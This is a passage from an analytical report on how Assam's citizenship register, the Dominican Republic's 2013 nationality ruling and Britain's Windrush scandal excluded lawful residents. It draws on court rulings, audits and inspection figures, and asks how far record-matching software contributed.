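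The rules were easier on some applicants. Officials could include people who were "originally inhabitants" of Assam, and their descendants, if the registering officer was satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that they were citizens. The rules did not define "originally inhabitants". In 2017 the Supreme Court accepted that officials could use a less strict process for these applicants, since it gave them no superior status. But a poor farmer with no birth certificate could pass if the officer regarded his community as indigenous, while a Muslim farmer of Bengali origin with the same gap in his papers had to fill it. Because people made this distinction, better matching software would not have removed it.

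Nobody outside the project can say how many people failed for each reason, because the authorities have not given the applicants their reasons.

### What the auditors found

The technology company Wipro was supposed to build one comprehensive program for the project. In 2016, Hajela wrote of more than 20 purpose-built applications. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that Wipro and a smaller firm, Bohniman Systems, had eventually added 215 utilities to the core software. The auditors found no record of what officials had required these tools to do. They called the development haphazard and noted that officials had given Bohniman much of its work without an open tender.

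The auditors' more serious finding was that the way the utilities had developed created a risk of data tampering that would leave no audit trail. An audit trail records who changed an entry, when, and what it contained before. Staff moved data in spreadsheets and on removable drives, and Bohniman kept interim data on servers belonging to GoDaddy, a commercial web host, although the tender required tighter control. The coordinator's office admitted that the drives had passwords but no encryption, and that it could not rule out leaks.

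The register's cost rose from a planned ₹2.9 billion to about ₹15.8 billion. Wipro's subcontractor paid the computer operators who handled the forms up to 49 per cent less than the minimum wage, although the project was paying Wipro two to three times what the operators received. Low pay was a poor way to staff a job in which one wrong letter can exclude somebody, though it doesn't prove that the operators made more mistakes.

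The auditors examined contracts and spending but did not test whether the entries were correct, and many of the programs had disappeared before they could inspect them. Their report therefore shows that tampering was possible, but not that it happened. Without an audit trail, a citizen cannot prove that an operator altered his father's name, and critics who believe that officials slipped foreigners onto the register cannot prove that either.

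### Too many exclusions or too few?

Almost everyone involved thinks the list is wrong, but they disagree about whether it leaves out too many people or too few. According to The Sentinel's *Supreme Court Admits AASU's Plea for Error-Free NRC*, Utpal Sarma, president of the students' union, complains that officials left out only 1.9 million people after spending so much money. The state government, led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), has also rejected the list. Hitesh Dev Sharma, a former coordinator of the register, has asked the Supreme Court to order a re-check, citing inaccuracies.

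There is some evidence that the register wrongly included people. In September 2019 police arrested Miraj Ali, who was on the register although a tribunal had declared him a foreigner six years earlier. Bhattacharyya reports that work on a central database of declared foreigners and doubtful voters had begun only the year before. Hajela had given the Supreme Court many examples of people misusing legacy data, and some others probably went undetected. But a case like Miraj Ali's shows only that the tribunal and the register disagreed, and tribunals can be wrong, as when one twice wrongly declared Rahim Ali a foreigner.

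Sarma's argument based on the total is weaker because it assumes that the true number of foreigners is known and is larger than 1.9 million. The central government once estimated that 5 million irregular migrants were living in Assam in 2001, but this was not a count, and matching it would not make a register accurate.

The evidence of wrongful exclusion goes beyond individual cases. Officials reversed more than half of the draft's exclusions, and the procedure failed women, children and people with misspelled records in identifiable ways. Nothing suggests that the last round of hearings caught all such errors, and the number remaining is unknown.

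A random sample could settle much of this if independent examiners checked both people on the list and people left off it. The state had earlier asked to re-verify 20 per cent of the included names in border areas and 10 per cent elsewhere, which could have revealed only wrongful inclusions. The Supreme Court refused this in July 2019, after Hajela reported that his staff had already re-checked 27 per cent of the names while handling claims. The state now wants a complete revision. Unless the rules change, that would put all 33 million people through the checks again, including those whose papers were barely sufficient last time.

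### The Foreigners' Tribunals

The register's rules send anyone who disputes their exclusion to a Foreigners' Tribunal. Assam has about 100 of these tribunals. They existed long before the update and also hear cases that police and election officials refer to them. A tribunal's finding that someone is a foreigner is binding on the register, as Rahim Ali's case showed, but tribunals do not have to follow the register. In April 2022 the register's coordinator asked them not to rely on it when deciding cases, so being listed does not protect someone the police suspect.

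The tribunals have often decided cases without hearing the person. The government told parliament in 2019 that tribunals had declared almost 64,000 people foreigners in their absence since 1985. In July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a group of such findings. IANS's *SC Sets Aside Foreigner Declarations in 24 Assam Cases* (2026) quotes Justice Vikram Nath as writing that a tribunal may proceed without an absent party but must still consider the case objectively. The court told the appellants to appear with their evidence within four weeks and barred coercive action against them in the meantime.

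Many of the 27 Assam residents declared foreigners had missed their hearings because of illness, poverty, illiteracy or confusion about the procedure, according to Hindustan Times' *A second chance for 27 Assam residents declared foreigners* (2026). The Supreme Court did not find that any of them was a citizen, and it left the burden of proof on them (The Pioneer, 2026, *Supreme Court Sets Aside Gauhati HC Verdict in 27 Assam Citizenship Cases*). A month earlier, it had halted the deportation of four women whom a tribunal had found to be foreigners (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Stays Deportation Of Four Women Declared As Foreigners*).

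In September 2025 the state cabinet approved a procedure under the Immigrants (Expulsion from Assam) Act of 1950 for expelling people without going through the tribunals. A district commissioner can give a suspected migrant ten days to prove citizenship, three more than Rahim Ali got in 2004, and order the person to leave if the evidence is not satisfactory.

### Appeals that have not started

People left off the register can appeal to a tribunal only after they receive a rejection slip, which gives the reason for the decision. They then have 120 days to appeal. The authorities have not issued any slips. In March 2021 the central government told Assam to issue them immediately, The Hindu reported. A few days later an official of the register said this was impossible without an order from the Supreme Court, because the state's request for re-verification was still pending there (SabrangIndia's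 *NRC officials awaiting SC order before issuing rejection slips*). The Registrar General of India, who is formally responsible for the register, had not published it in the official gazette, so the list was not legally final. Firstpost attributes the delay to the registrar's awkward position between the home ministry and a ruling party that rejected the list.

Little had changed by late 2026. Muslim organisations and a minority students' union asked the Supreme Court to order the authorities to issue rejection slips to the 1.9 million and identity cards to the 31.1 million on the list, some of whom still face harassment. In August the court ordered the central and Assam governments to respond and added a request for re-verification to the case (Mehta, *Supreme Court Seeks Centre, Assam Replies On NRC Identity Cards*). In September the state asked for two more months to reply (The Sentinel,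 *Assam Government Seeks 2 Months From SC to Reply*). In October the central government told the court that the authorities had not yet begun issuing the slips (Hindustan Times, *Yet to begin issuing rejection slips to 1.9 million*, 2026). On 17 November the court agreed to consider the students' union's petition to re-examine the whole register.

The tribunals could not cope with the appeals if the rejection slips were issued now. They decided an average of about 27,000 cases a year between 2016 and 2020, and had 140,050 pending at the end of that period. At that rate, 1.9 million appeals would take about 70 years. After 2019 the government announced 200 additional tribunals. The state recruited members for them but let their terms lapse in 2022, when they still had no appeals from the register to hear.

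The delay leaves people unable to clear their names and under a suspicion that officials could act on at any time. But it has also kept them out of tribunals that place the burden of proof on them and have a long record of ruling in people's absence. An appeal would help only if these tribunals judged cases better than the officials who made the original mistake.

### How many are stateless?

Exclusion from the register has not by itself made any of the 1.9 million people legally stateless. The home ministry said in 2019 that only a tribunal can declare someone a foreigner, and the government promised that excluded people would keep their existing rights until they had exhausted their legal remedies. India has therefore not yet taken the position that they are not its nationals, which it would have to do for them to be stateless under the 1954 definition.

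Some of the 1.9 million are in a worse position because a tribunal has separately declared them foreigners. Those whom Bangladesh does not recognise either are probably stateless, as Rahim Ali arguably was, while others may be Bangladeshi nationals. Neither India nor Bangladesh has published figures that separate the two groups, so nobody can reliably say what percentage are stateless. The number of people whom tribunals declared foreigners in their absence, 64,000, can't be used instead, because some of them later won their cases and the tribunals also ruled against people who did appear.

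"Administrative statelessness" at best partly describes the situation of most of the 1.9 million. The term fits a citizen whom an office turns away because his name is missing from the register, but not someone who still votes and receives rations as before. A great many of the 1.9 million could become fully stateless if the appeals begin under the present rules and Bangladesh continues to accept only people whose nationality it has confirmed.

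## How did a review of birth records cost Dominicans of Haitian descent their nationality?

Officials in the Dominican Republic often had the birth record in front of them, whereas many people in Assam failed the checks because nobody could find an old record or connect them to it. Juliana Deguis Pierre's father, a labourer from Haiti, registered her birth in the town of Yamasá in 1984, in the same book that registrars used for Dominicans. In 2008 she took her birth certificate to the local documentation centre to apply for an identity card. Staff kept the certificate and, by her account, refused her the card because her surnames were Haitian.

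In September 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that Juliana Deguis Pierre had never been Dominican, because her parents had been "in transit" when she was born. It also ordered officials to look for similar entries in every birth register since 1929. Judges and officials made all these decisions, and software at most helped them search the registers. Congress partly reversed the ruling's effects in 2014, but thousands of people still have no Dominican papers.

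### Citizenship by birth and people "in transit"

From 1929 to 2010, Dominican constitutions gave citizenship to everyone born in the country except the legitimate children of foreign diplomats and of foreigners in transit. No constitution in that period clearly defined "in transit". *Investigación sobre Implementación de la Ley 169-14* (Santana Nina, 2022), a study for the civic organisation Participación Ciudadana, cites research showing that, as a result, some children of undocumented migrants were entered in the civil register and obtained Dominican identity documents.

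Many of these migrants came to cut sugar cane. The sugar companies had agreed to pay for their identity cards and permits, but avoided doing so to save tax. They also kept the workers' own documents. Families settled in the companies' camps, called *bateyes*, and Deguis came from one of them.

A 2004 migration law made these families' position worse. It counted seasonal workers as people in transit, along with tourists and business visitors. A foreign mother without legal residence now had to register her child at her own country's consulate, unless the father was Dominican. Hospitals had to give her a pink birth certificate instead of the usual one, and registrars had to enter the child in a separate book for foreigners.

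In September 2005 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states that accept its jurisdiction, ruled against the Dominican Republic in the case of two girls, Yean and Bosico. It held that a state must set a reasonable time limit on "in transit" status and cannot treat a foreigner who has developed ties to the country as someone passing through. Three months later the Dominican Supreme Court upheld the 2004 law. It reasoned that if the child of a visitor with permission to stay is not Dominican, the child of a mother who cannot show that she entered lawfully has an even weaker claim.

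The two courts used different tests for whether a parent was in transit. The Supreme Court asked whether the parent had legal permission to live in the country, and the Inter-American Court asked how settled the parent was. A cane cutter who had spent thirty years in a *batey* without a residence permit was in transit under the Supreme Court's test but not under the Inter-American Court's.

### How a withheld copy blocked everything else

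The Central Electoral Board runs both the civil register and the identity card service. In March 2007 it told registrars to examine birth records closely before issuing copies, because of complaints that some offices had issued certificates to foreigners who had not shown legal residence. In April it opened the separate register for children of non-resident foreign mothers. In December it told registrars to suspend copies of any record that seemed irregular until the board decided whether it was valid. According to the board, the people affected had to prove legal residence, which could mean documenting a parent's status decades earlier.

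The original entry stayed in the book, and no court had annulled it. But a person needs a birth certificate to get an identity card, and needs the card for most other things. Deguis told the courts that without an identity card she could not get a decent job, vote, move about freely or register her two children. Rafael Toussaint, aged 26, could not marry his fiancée, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stateless people in Dominican Republic hope to regain citizenship* (2014). Global Issues' *What does it Take to Solve a Statelessness Crisis?* (2017) also reports limited schooling and great difficulty getting healthcare. In March 2014 immigration officers stopped Deguis at Santo Domingo airport. She had a travel document from the US State Department, but no passport from any country (Harrington Reddy, *Dominican ruling strands the suddenly stateless*, 2014).

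In October 2011 the board told registrars to release the certificates of people under investigation while court rulings were pending. Deguis still did not have hers when she sued the following year. The board sent nobody to the hearing, but the judge rejected her claim because she had brought only a photocopy of her birth certificate. She had handed in the original when she applied for the card.

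### The Constitutional Court's judgment

The Constitutional Court agreed that a photocopy was no reason to dismiss the case, but it then decided the case itself and ruled against her in judgment 168/13. *Dominican Republic Constitutional Court Ruling TC/0168/13* (2014), an unofficial translation from the Haitian American Lawyers Association of New York, sets out the court's reasoning.

The court applied the 1966 constitution, which was in force when Deguis was born. It interpreted "in transit" using a 1939 immigration law that divided temporary foreigners into four classes: visitors, travellers on their way to another country, ship and aircraft crews, and seasonal labourers with their families. The court held that the phrase covered all four. Deguis's father had identified himself to the registrar with a numbered document that was not a Dominican identity card. The court inferred from this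 that her parents were seasonal labourers without legal residence, and concluded that she was not Dominican.

This reasoning has several weaknesses. The "in transit" exception is ten years older than the law the court used to interpret it, and that law lists travellers in transit and seasonal labourers separately. The court also relied on older rulings that linked transit to a lack of legal residence, but those rulings concerned the deposit foreigners must pay to bring a lawsuit, and one of the litigants was a foreign company. The new constitution of 2010 excluded the children of people "residing illegally" as well as those of people in transit. Its drafters would hardly have needed the extra words if the old phrase already covered both groups, but the court regarded the new wording as merely a fuller explanation.

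However, the exception was long-standing, and the Supreme Court had read it in much the same way in 2005. Other countries also limit citizenship by birth. The court cited Colombia, where a child of foreigners qualifies only if a parent has a resident's visa.

The central dispute was whether the judgment took nationality away from anyone. Dominican Today's *Constitutional Court defends controversial ruling* (2013) reports that Chief Justice Milton Ray Guevara denied this, saying that the people affected had never been Dominican by birth. About three weeks earlier, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, or IACHR (2013), had said that the judgment retroactively changed the rules in force from 1929 to 2010 and would strip tens of thousands of people of their citizenship. The state's own conduct supports the commission, since for decades its registrars had accepted these births and its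 offices had issued identity cards and passports based on them. The court attributed this to poor controls and irregular registration.

The court also said Deguis would not be stateless, because Haiti's constitution gives nationality to children born abroad to Haitian parents. That might make her Haitian on paper, but the 1954 definition depends on whether Haiti actually considers her a national. To get Haitian documents, she would need to prove her parents' nationality. The court said her parents should have registered her at a Haitian consulate, but she could hardly do that for them 29 years later.

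The court extended its ruling to everyone in a similar position, although a ruling on an individual's rights normally binds only the parties. It gave the electoral board a year, with the option of a second, to go through all birth registers from June 1929 onwards. The board had to list every foreigner it found, make a second list of those registered irregularly, and move their entries to new books for foreigners. The oldest people affected were 84. The court ordered that Deguis get her certificate back so that another court could decide whether it was valid, and that she receive a temporary permit to stay in the country where she was born.

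Two of the thirteen judges, Ana Isabel Bonilla Hernández and Katia Miguelina Jiménez Martínez, dissented. Bonilla objected that the majority had interpreted the 1966 constitution restrictively and retroactively. She began from the state's duty to guarantee the dignity and basic rights of everyone living in its territory, whether or not they are citizens.

### How many people did it affect?

The electoral board first put the number of people affected at 24,392. Its president said this proved human rights groups wrong to estimate 200,000, according to Fox News' *Dominican Republic says 24,000 affected by controversial ruling on migrant kids' citizenship*. The board had counted only people in its own registers, so its figure left out anyone whose birth was never registered. It also undercounted the people in those registers. By 2015 the audit had found about 55,000 of them, and the total later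 rose to about 61,000.

There are only estimates of how many people had no birth entry. Latin Post (2015) put the group at 110,000 in early 2015, when the government was working through their applications. Two years later, Global Issues wrote that 84 per cent of the group had been unable to register. Since 8,768 people applied, that implies a total of about 55,000, half the earlier estimate.

Santana Nina used a 2017 national survey of immigrants and their children to estimate that 86,769 people born in the country before 2010 had two Haitian-born parents, and that at least 23,700 of them had no birth certificate from any country. She added those without birth certificates to the people who were registered or had applied, and estimated that the judgment had deprived roughly 91,700 people of their nationality. This is probably the most careful of the totals, but it may miss people who avoided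 interviewers for fear of deportation. It may also miss migrants' grandchildren, because the survey classified people by where their parents were born.

The loss can also pass to children born since 2010, who qualify for nationality only if a parent is Dominican or a legal resident. The survey estimated that 46,235 children born between 2010 and 2017 had no documents.

### What Law 169-14 restored

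Congress passed Law 169-14 in May 2014, after protests at home and abroad. The law left the court's interpretation in place but made special arrangements for two groups born between June 1929 and April 2007.

*Group A* consists of people whose births were already in the civil register. The electoral board had to validate their entries free of charge, with effect from birth, and give them identity cards. It could refuse only if the person was responsible for fraud in the record. In June 2015 the president announced that the government had certified about 55,000 people. Latin Post's *Dominican Republic Certifies 55,000 Descendants of Immigrants as Citizens* (2015) quotes an Amnesty International campaigner who said that this would be good news once it took effect for all of them. By September 2021, only about 26,000 had collected their cards.

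The 35,000 people without cards include some who have died or emigrated, and Santana Nina estimates that about 12,000 of them are of Haitian descent. But many people who tried to get their documents ran into obstacles. In the 2017 survey, half of Group A said their main difficulty was having to visit the board many times. Among people with two Haitian-born parents who had not received documents, 45 per cent said this was because their parents were foreigners, which the law had told officials to overlook. Others never applied, because they had no guidance, could not afford the journey or feared it was a trick to deport them.

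The board also created duplicate birth entries. It left about 31,000 people in the ordinary books but copied the entries of about 28,000 into a special one, and a duplicate is grounds for asking a court to annul one of the two entries. A list from the board shows 119 annulment suits. Nine of them concern people with at least one Dominican parent, who are citizens by descent even on the Constitutional Court's reading. The board's legal adviser told Santana Nina that the suits were only meant to remove duplicates, and that these people could still get their papers. Anyone the board refuses now has a slower remedy, because in April 2022 the Constitutional Court sent such cases to ordinary litigation instead of the fast procedure that Deguis had used.

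*Group B* consists of people born in the country whose births had not been registered. They had to register as foreigners, obtain residence and, after two years, apply for naturalisation. Applicants had 90 days, later extended by another 90, to prove where they were born. They could use a hospital certificate, a midwife's sworn statement, statements from Dominican relatives, or a notarised declaration by seven Dominican witnesses. By 9 January 2015, with about three weeks left, only 5,345 people had applied.

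The interior ministry approved 7,159 of the 8,768 people who applied, but only 1,835 had asked for naturalisation when the office handling their cases closed in March 2020 because of Covid-19. Other services reopened that year, but this office did not. The deputy minister responsible told Santana Nina in 2022 that it would stay closed because, in his view, the law's deadline had long passed. Meanwhile, most of the residence permits had expired. Renewal normally requires a passport from the applicant's country of origin, which few people in Group B can get. Without a valid permit, they risk deportation.

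Santana Nina's figures show how far each group had got by October 2022.

| Group | Number of people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A: birth already registered | About 61,000 | About 26,000 had Dominican identity cards |
| B: birth not registered, applied in time | 8,768 applied, 7,159 approved | 799 had naturalisation decrees, none had Dominican documents |
| Missed the deadline, or born between April 2007 and January 2010 | At least 23,700 | No legal route to nationality |

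The 799 people with decrees are a clear example of administrative statelessness. Presidents granted them nationality in 2020 and 2021, but they could not get papers because the ministry had not sworn them in. Santana Nina argues that under the naturalisation law they became Dominican when the official gazette published the decrees, even though they had not taken the oath.

### The Inter-American Court and the argument from sovereignty

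In December 2013 a delegation from the Inter-American Commission visited the country and advised the government to restore nationality automatically, without making people register as foreigners first. Law 169-14 still required Group B to register as foreigners.

The Inter-American Court ruled in August 2014 in a case about Dominicans and Haitians whom the state had expelled. It unanimously found that the state had violated rights including those to nationality, a name and identity. It also found that judgment 168/13 breached the duty to ensure equality before the law. The court said that treating people born before 2010 as foreigners amounted to retroactively taking away their nationality. Naturalisation did not remedy this, because it offered them, as a favour and for a limited time, the nationality they should have had from birth.

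In the Deguis case, the electoral board appealed to sovereignty, arguing that each state decides for itself who its nationals are. The Constitutional Court agreed, and added that national authorities should have latitude on a subject so sensitive in Dominican society. States have wide discretion over nationality, but only within their treaty obligations, as the court acknowledged in its judgment, and the Dominican Republic had joined the American Convention on Human Rights.

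In November 2014, about ten weeks after the Inter-American Court's ruling, the Constitutional Court held that the president's 1999 acceptance of the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction was unconstitutional because Congress had never ratified it. Four judges dissented. The decision gave the state a reason not to comply with the ruling, but it did not address the finding that people had lost their nationality retroactively. In 2019 the Constitutional Court, with some new members, held that Inter-American judgments need no approval from Dominican courts to be valid.

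### Where things stood in 2026

The government naturalised only 169 foreigners in 2025. Most came from countries other than Haiti, and Venezuelans and Cubans were the largest groups (Dominican Today, *Venezuelans and Cubans lead naturalizations in Dominican Republic in 2025*, 2026). At that rate, naturalising Group B would take decades.

In July 2026 the Constitutional Court found that delays in naturalising 16 people who already had presidential decrees had violated their fundamental rights, and gave the interior ministry ten days to complete the process (Rosario 2026, *El TC ordena concluir en 10 días la naturalización de haitianos*). They had been waiting since 2020. The court set a fine of 5,000 pesos for each day of further delay, according to Acento's *TC obliga a juramentar a naturalizados que esperan desde 2020*. The ruling helps these 16 directly and sets a precedent for others,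 but Acento's commentary *Analizando la sentencia 0473/26 del TC a 13 años de la 0168/13* (2026) says that thousands remain in legal limbo.

In September, campaigners rallied outside the National Palace to demand a definitive solution (Dominican Today's *Organizations rally outside National Palace for recognition of nationality* (2026)). The movement Reconoci.do said people born in the country still could not obtain identity documents or renew records the authorities had already issued, according to Ensegundos.do's *Haitianos siguen ejerciendo presión sobre la sentencia 168-13* (2026). El Día's *Ley propone entregar cédula a quienes viven en RD* (2026) describes a bill, reported in November, that would give an identity card to residents without a nationality, including people who had used a Dominican card for years. The card would make daily life easier, but it would not settle their claim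 to be Dominican, because they would receive it as people without a nationality.

### How much did software matter?

The exclusion came from a new reading of two words in the constitution. The electoral board began excluding people in 2007 by sending clerks written instructions, which they could apply by checking a surname or the parents' documents. Santana Nina's account of the later audit mentions no program that scored or flagged people.

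Digital records probably mattered more to the scale of the exclusion. Under the 2007 instructions, officials scrutinized people mainly when they asked for a copy of their birth certificate, so someone who never asked might never be noticed. The audit covered 78 years of registrations, whether or not anyone had requested a document. The court mentioned that officials were already scanning the registers, and it allowed the board to compile its lists digitally. Clerks could have done the same work from paper, but far more slowly. Once a government can search its whole register, it can apply a new interpretation of the law to everyone in it with little effort.

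Deguis needed a legal limit on reopening a registration that the state had accepted decades earlier. Better record matching would not have helped her, because the Constitutional Court had no doubt who she was, even though her surname appeared in her papers as Deguis, Diguis and Dequis and her own court filing named two different people as her parents. A more accurate program would only have found people in her position sooner.

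Restoring people's status has been much less systematic than the audit. Each person has had to deal with the electoral board, and those in Group B with the interior ministry and the migration office as well. Even people with new identity cards may miss out on welfare, because the government chooses recipients from a register of poor households that it last updated by survey in 2017. Santana Nina suspects that many people who got their cards later are missing from the register, and she recommends that officials check it against the identity card records to find them.

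## Why did Britain treat Windrush residents as illegal immigrants?

The Dominican electoral board had birth records for the people it excluded, but Britain's Home Office, which is in charge of immigration, often had no records of people who had come from the Caribbean in the 1950s and 1960s and stayed. These people had a legal right to live in Britain, but nobody had recorded it. Laws passed in 2014 and 2016 made it harder to rent a home, open a bank account or keep a driving licence without proof of that right, and people who had no proof began to look like illegal immigrants. Some lost jobs or benefits, and the Home Office detained others or made them leave the country.

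The Windrush generation is named after the *Empire Windrush*, a ship that brought hundreds of Caribbean passengers to England in 1948. The Home Office used rule-based software to compare lists of names, but caseworkers, employers and landlords made most of the damaging decisions. The scandal left few people, if any, legally stateless.

### A right that nobody wrote down

A Jamaican who landed in Britain in 1955 was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, just as a Londoner was, and could stay as long as he liked. When Jamaica became independent in 1962, he normally became a Jamaican citizen instead, automatically. The Immigration Act 1971 ended large-scale immigration from the Commonwealth. When it came into force in 1973, people who had already settled in Britain received indefinite leave to remain, a right to live there with no time limit.

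Windrush residents had an automatic right to live in Britain. The Home Office gave many of them no document, kept no record of their status and did not require them to obtain proof, according to *Handling of the Windrush situation* (2018), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. The 2011 census counted 599,078 residents born in the Commonwealth who had arrived before 1971, many of whom had British passports by then. But in 2014 the Home Office estimated that about 500,000 settled migrants had no biometric residence permit, the card that had become the usual proof of status. Officials had briefed ministers on the problem several times since at least 2013, yet the Home Office never issued the cards systematically.

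Landing cards that recorded passengers' arrivals in the 1950s and 1960s could have supplied part of the missing proof, but the Home Office destroyed thousands of them in 2010. A former employee told The Guardian in 2018 that colleagues had used the cards to confirm when people arrived. The Home Office replied that a date of entry did not prove that someone had gone on living in Britain.

This answer is partly right, because indefinite leave lapses if the holder spends more than two years abroad. But a person with a landing card from 1964 would have had only the later years to account for, and a caseworker could have seen at once that the 1971 Act might protect them. The Home Office also needed arrival dates later, when it searched for people it had mistreated. Its database did not record when anyone had arrived, so it had to search by nationality and date of birth.

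### How a lawful resident came to look unlawful

Ministers called the policy the "hostile environment". They expected illegal immigrants to leave, or not to come, if daily life became difficult enough. Employers already had to check that new staff could work legally. The two Acts extended such checks to landlords and banks, and allowed the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) to revoke the driving licences of people with no right to be in the country. Hospitals had charged overseas visitors since 1982, and from October 2017 they had to charge them before any non-urgent treatment.

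Landlords could check whether a prospective tenant had a passport or permit, but not whether he had arrived in 1965. They could be fined for letting to someone without the right to rent, so it was safer to choose tenants with clear papers. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, reported in 2015 that the rental checks had led to discrimination. The immigration inspectorate later found that the Home Office's evaluation had "explained away" such concerns.

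The Home Office also sent lists of suspected illegal residents to other public bodies. When it turned down an application and had no evidence that the person had left the UK, the record went automatically into a "migration refusal pool", which held about 126,000 records in September 2018. Enforcement teams used the pool to find people to detain or remove. Until March 2018 it could include people whose applications had failed only because they paid the wrong fee or sent the wrong evidence.

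A Windrush resident who tried to get proof of his status could therefore end up on the list. Suppose a man who came from Barbados in 1965 applies in 2015 for a card confirming that his stay has no time limit. He pays the wrong fee, and the Home Office rejects the form. He still has the right to live in Britain, but the pool now records him as having no known right to be there. If his details match a driving licence and the official who checks his file misses the mistake, he gets a letter giving him ten working days to explain why he should keep the licence.

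The National Audit Office's figures for the records sent out in 2017–18 cover migrants of all kinds, and many of the people affected may have had no right to stay.

| Recipient | Records sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DVLA | 107,201 | 4,271 licences revoked (4,097 by the DVLA's own count) |
| HM Revenue and Customs | 122,527 | 621 benefits or tax credits stopped |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 29,050 | 205 benefits or tax credits stopped |

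These bodies relied on the Home Office to be right about each person's status. The department's own enforcement teams did not reconsider a refusal either, unless new evidence emerged.

### Papers for every year

To show that he was in Britain legally, the man from Barbados would have to prove decades of residence. Caseworkers commonly asked for official documents for each year, by some accounts as many as four. For someone who arrived in 1965 and applied in 2015, that could mean 200 documents. Schools close, employers throw out old pay records, and few people keep bills for decades. The National Audit Office read the Home Office's summaries of 164 cases and found that some applicants had faced a very high or unrealistic evidence threshold.

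The government already had much of the proof in its files. Paulette Wilson came from Jamaica as a child in 1968, worked as a cook, including at the House of Commons, and paid National Insurance contributions for 34 years. The Guardian reported in 2017 that the Home Office had nevertheless classed her as an illegal immigrant, detained her for a week and prepared to send her to Jamaica.

Caseworkers handling ordinary applications did not ask the tax and benefits departments for their records on the applicant, although the Home Office was sending those departments more than 150,000 records a year so that they could stop people's payments. The government could compare its files, but it did so to find people to penalise and left residents to prove their own case.

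In April 2018, the Home Office set up a taskforce for Windrush residents. Its caseworkers telephoned applicants, asked two government departments for their records and worked out which status suited each person best. Officials waived the fees, including £1,330 for naturalisation, and a minister had to approve every refusal. By the end of September, the taskforce had given 2,658 people documents confirming their status.

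### How often were the lists wrong?

The best measurements predate the scandal. Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported on two of the lists in *An inspection of the ‘hostile environment’ measures relating to driving licences* (2016).

Banks had to refuse a current account to anyone on a list that software extracted each week from the Home Office's casework database. No official checked the names before they went out. Inspectors read the immigration files of 169 people whom a financial institution's search had matched to the list. Seventeen of them, or 10 per cent, should not have been on it. Nine had permission to stay, six had applications pending and two had appeals pending. One of the nine was a Jamaican with permission until June 2016. Although that permission still stood, the Home Office added this person to the list after refusing their request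 to change the conditions of their stay, and nobody noticed the mistake until the inspection.

For driving licences, the DVLA's computer looked for the same name, birth date and postcode in its own records. A "fuzzy" match needed only the first initial of the forename. Home Office staff then checked each person's file before asking the DVLA to revoke the licence. Even so, inspectors examined 39 revocations that had begun this way and found that five were wrong. All five people had left Britain before their permission expired, but the database had recorded their departure late or not at all. The warning letters went to their old British addresses, so they may still not know that their licences were revoked.

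Because the samples are small, the true share of errors could be anywhere from 6 to 16 per cent for the bank matches and from 6 to 27 per cent for the licences, if the inspectors chose the cases at random. Neither sample consisted of Windrush residents, so the results show how unreliable the Home Office's data on immigration status were, but not how many elderly Jamaicans were harmed by the errors.

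Both figures are also shares of the people the lists flagged, who were a tiny fraction of everyone checked. One online portal for banks handled 651,017 searches in 2015 and returned 112 full matches. If a tenth of those matches were wrong, there would have been about one wrong match in every 58,000 searches. Bank staff would almost never have seen one, but the people wrongly matched would have been refused an account.

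The software usually found the right person but attached the wrong status to him, and better matching would have made this error more frequent. Bolt found that most of the fuzzy matches were correct, and staff stopped comparing photographs in 2016 partly because the comparison ruled out so few matches. In Assam, by contrast, the main difficulty was matching names.

Complaints revealed only some of the errors. In 2015 the Home Office asked the DVLA to revoke 9,732 licences, and the same year 259 people got theirs back after showing that they had permission to stay or had already applied for it. That is under 3 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the inspectors' small sample. Part of the difference may come from people like the five who had left the country, who never received the letter and so were unlikely to complain. Home Office managers told the inspectors they were comfortable with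 the number of reinstatements. The Prime Minister's Office had set a target of 10,000 revocations for 2014–15, and the Home Office reported meeting it.

Bolt made 14 recommendations. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office rejected only one, which was to remove people from the bank list who should not be on it.

### The search for past victims

In 2018 the Home Office searched its files for people it had wrongly detained or removed since 2002. It took 11,800 cases of people from twelve Caribbean countries who were born before 1973, and looked for any sign that they had been in Britain before that year. It found such signs in 164 cases. Border officials had briefly held 72 of these people and then let them in. Another 74 seemed to have lost their status by spending more than two years abroad. The remaining 18 had lived in Britain continuously but could not prove it, and the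 Home Office accepted that it had probably wronged them. It had detained and released seven of them. The other eleven had left the country, some after officials served them papers stating that they had no right to stay.

The true number is probably higher than 18. The review could find only people whose files contained some trace of an early arrival, and many Windrush residents got into trouble because their files contained none. Officials also tried to exclude foreign criminals, but the Home Office later admitted that the definition of crime they used was too broad. Some of the 74 may have been wronged too, since people whom officials mistakenly refused re-entry could pass the two-year limit while trying to return.

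The Home Office also did not look at about 160,000 files on people from other Commonwealth countries, because it considered the effort disproportionate. The National Audit Office found no adequate evidence for this judgement, and 27 per cent of the people the taskforce had helped were not from the Caribbean.

A separate review covered sanctions such as revoked licences. It began with about 114,000 possible matches between Home Office data and other bodies' records, and narrowed them to about 2,000 Caribbean nationals born before 1973. Early results suggested that at least 25 of them, or 1.3 per cent, had been wrongly sanctioned. The figure leaves out anyone dismissed by an employer or turned away by a landlord, because the Home Office does not collect the data needed to identify them all.

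The Home Office had plenty of warning. In 2014 the Legal Action Group, a charity, published *Chasing Status*, which included case studies of nine victims that Harlow (2020) describes as distressing. The government told the House of Lords that a "small number" of people might be affected, and did nothing further. Caribbean ministers raised the matter with Britain in April 2016. The issue became a national scandal only when The Guardian and its reporter Amelia Gentleman took it up from about 2017.

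The official inquiry, led by Wendy Williams, an inspector of constabulary, concluded in March 2020 that the scandal was "foreseeable and avoidable", as the New Law Journal's *Windrush inquiry concludes scandal was ‘foreseeable’* (2020) reports. Williams traced its causes to immigration and nationality laws going back to the 1960s, which aimed to restrict who could live in Britain. She also found that the Home Office's failings matched some elements of the definition of institutional racism. *Lessons learned review*, from the immigration law information service EIN, quotes her finding of "ignorance and thoughtlessness" about race. Equally Ours' *Home Office independent report* summarises her account of a culture of disbelief and carelessness, which helps to explain why a missing document counted so heavily against people.

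### Were the victims British citizens?

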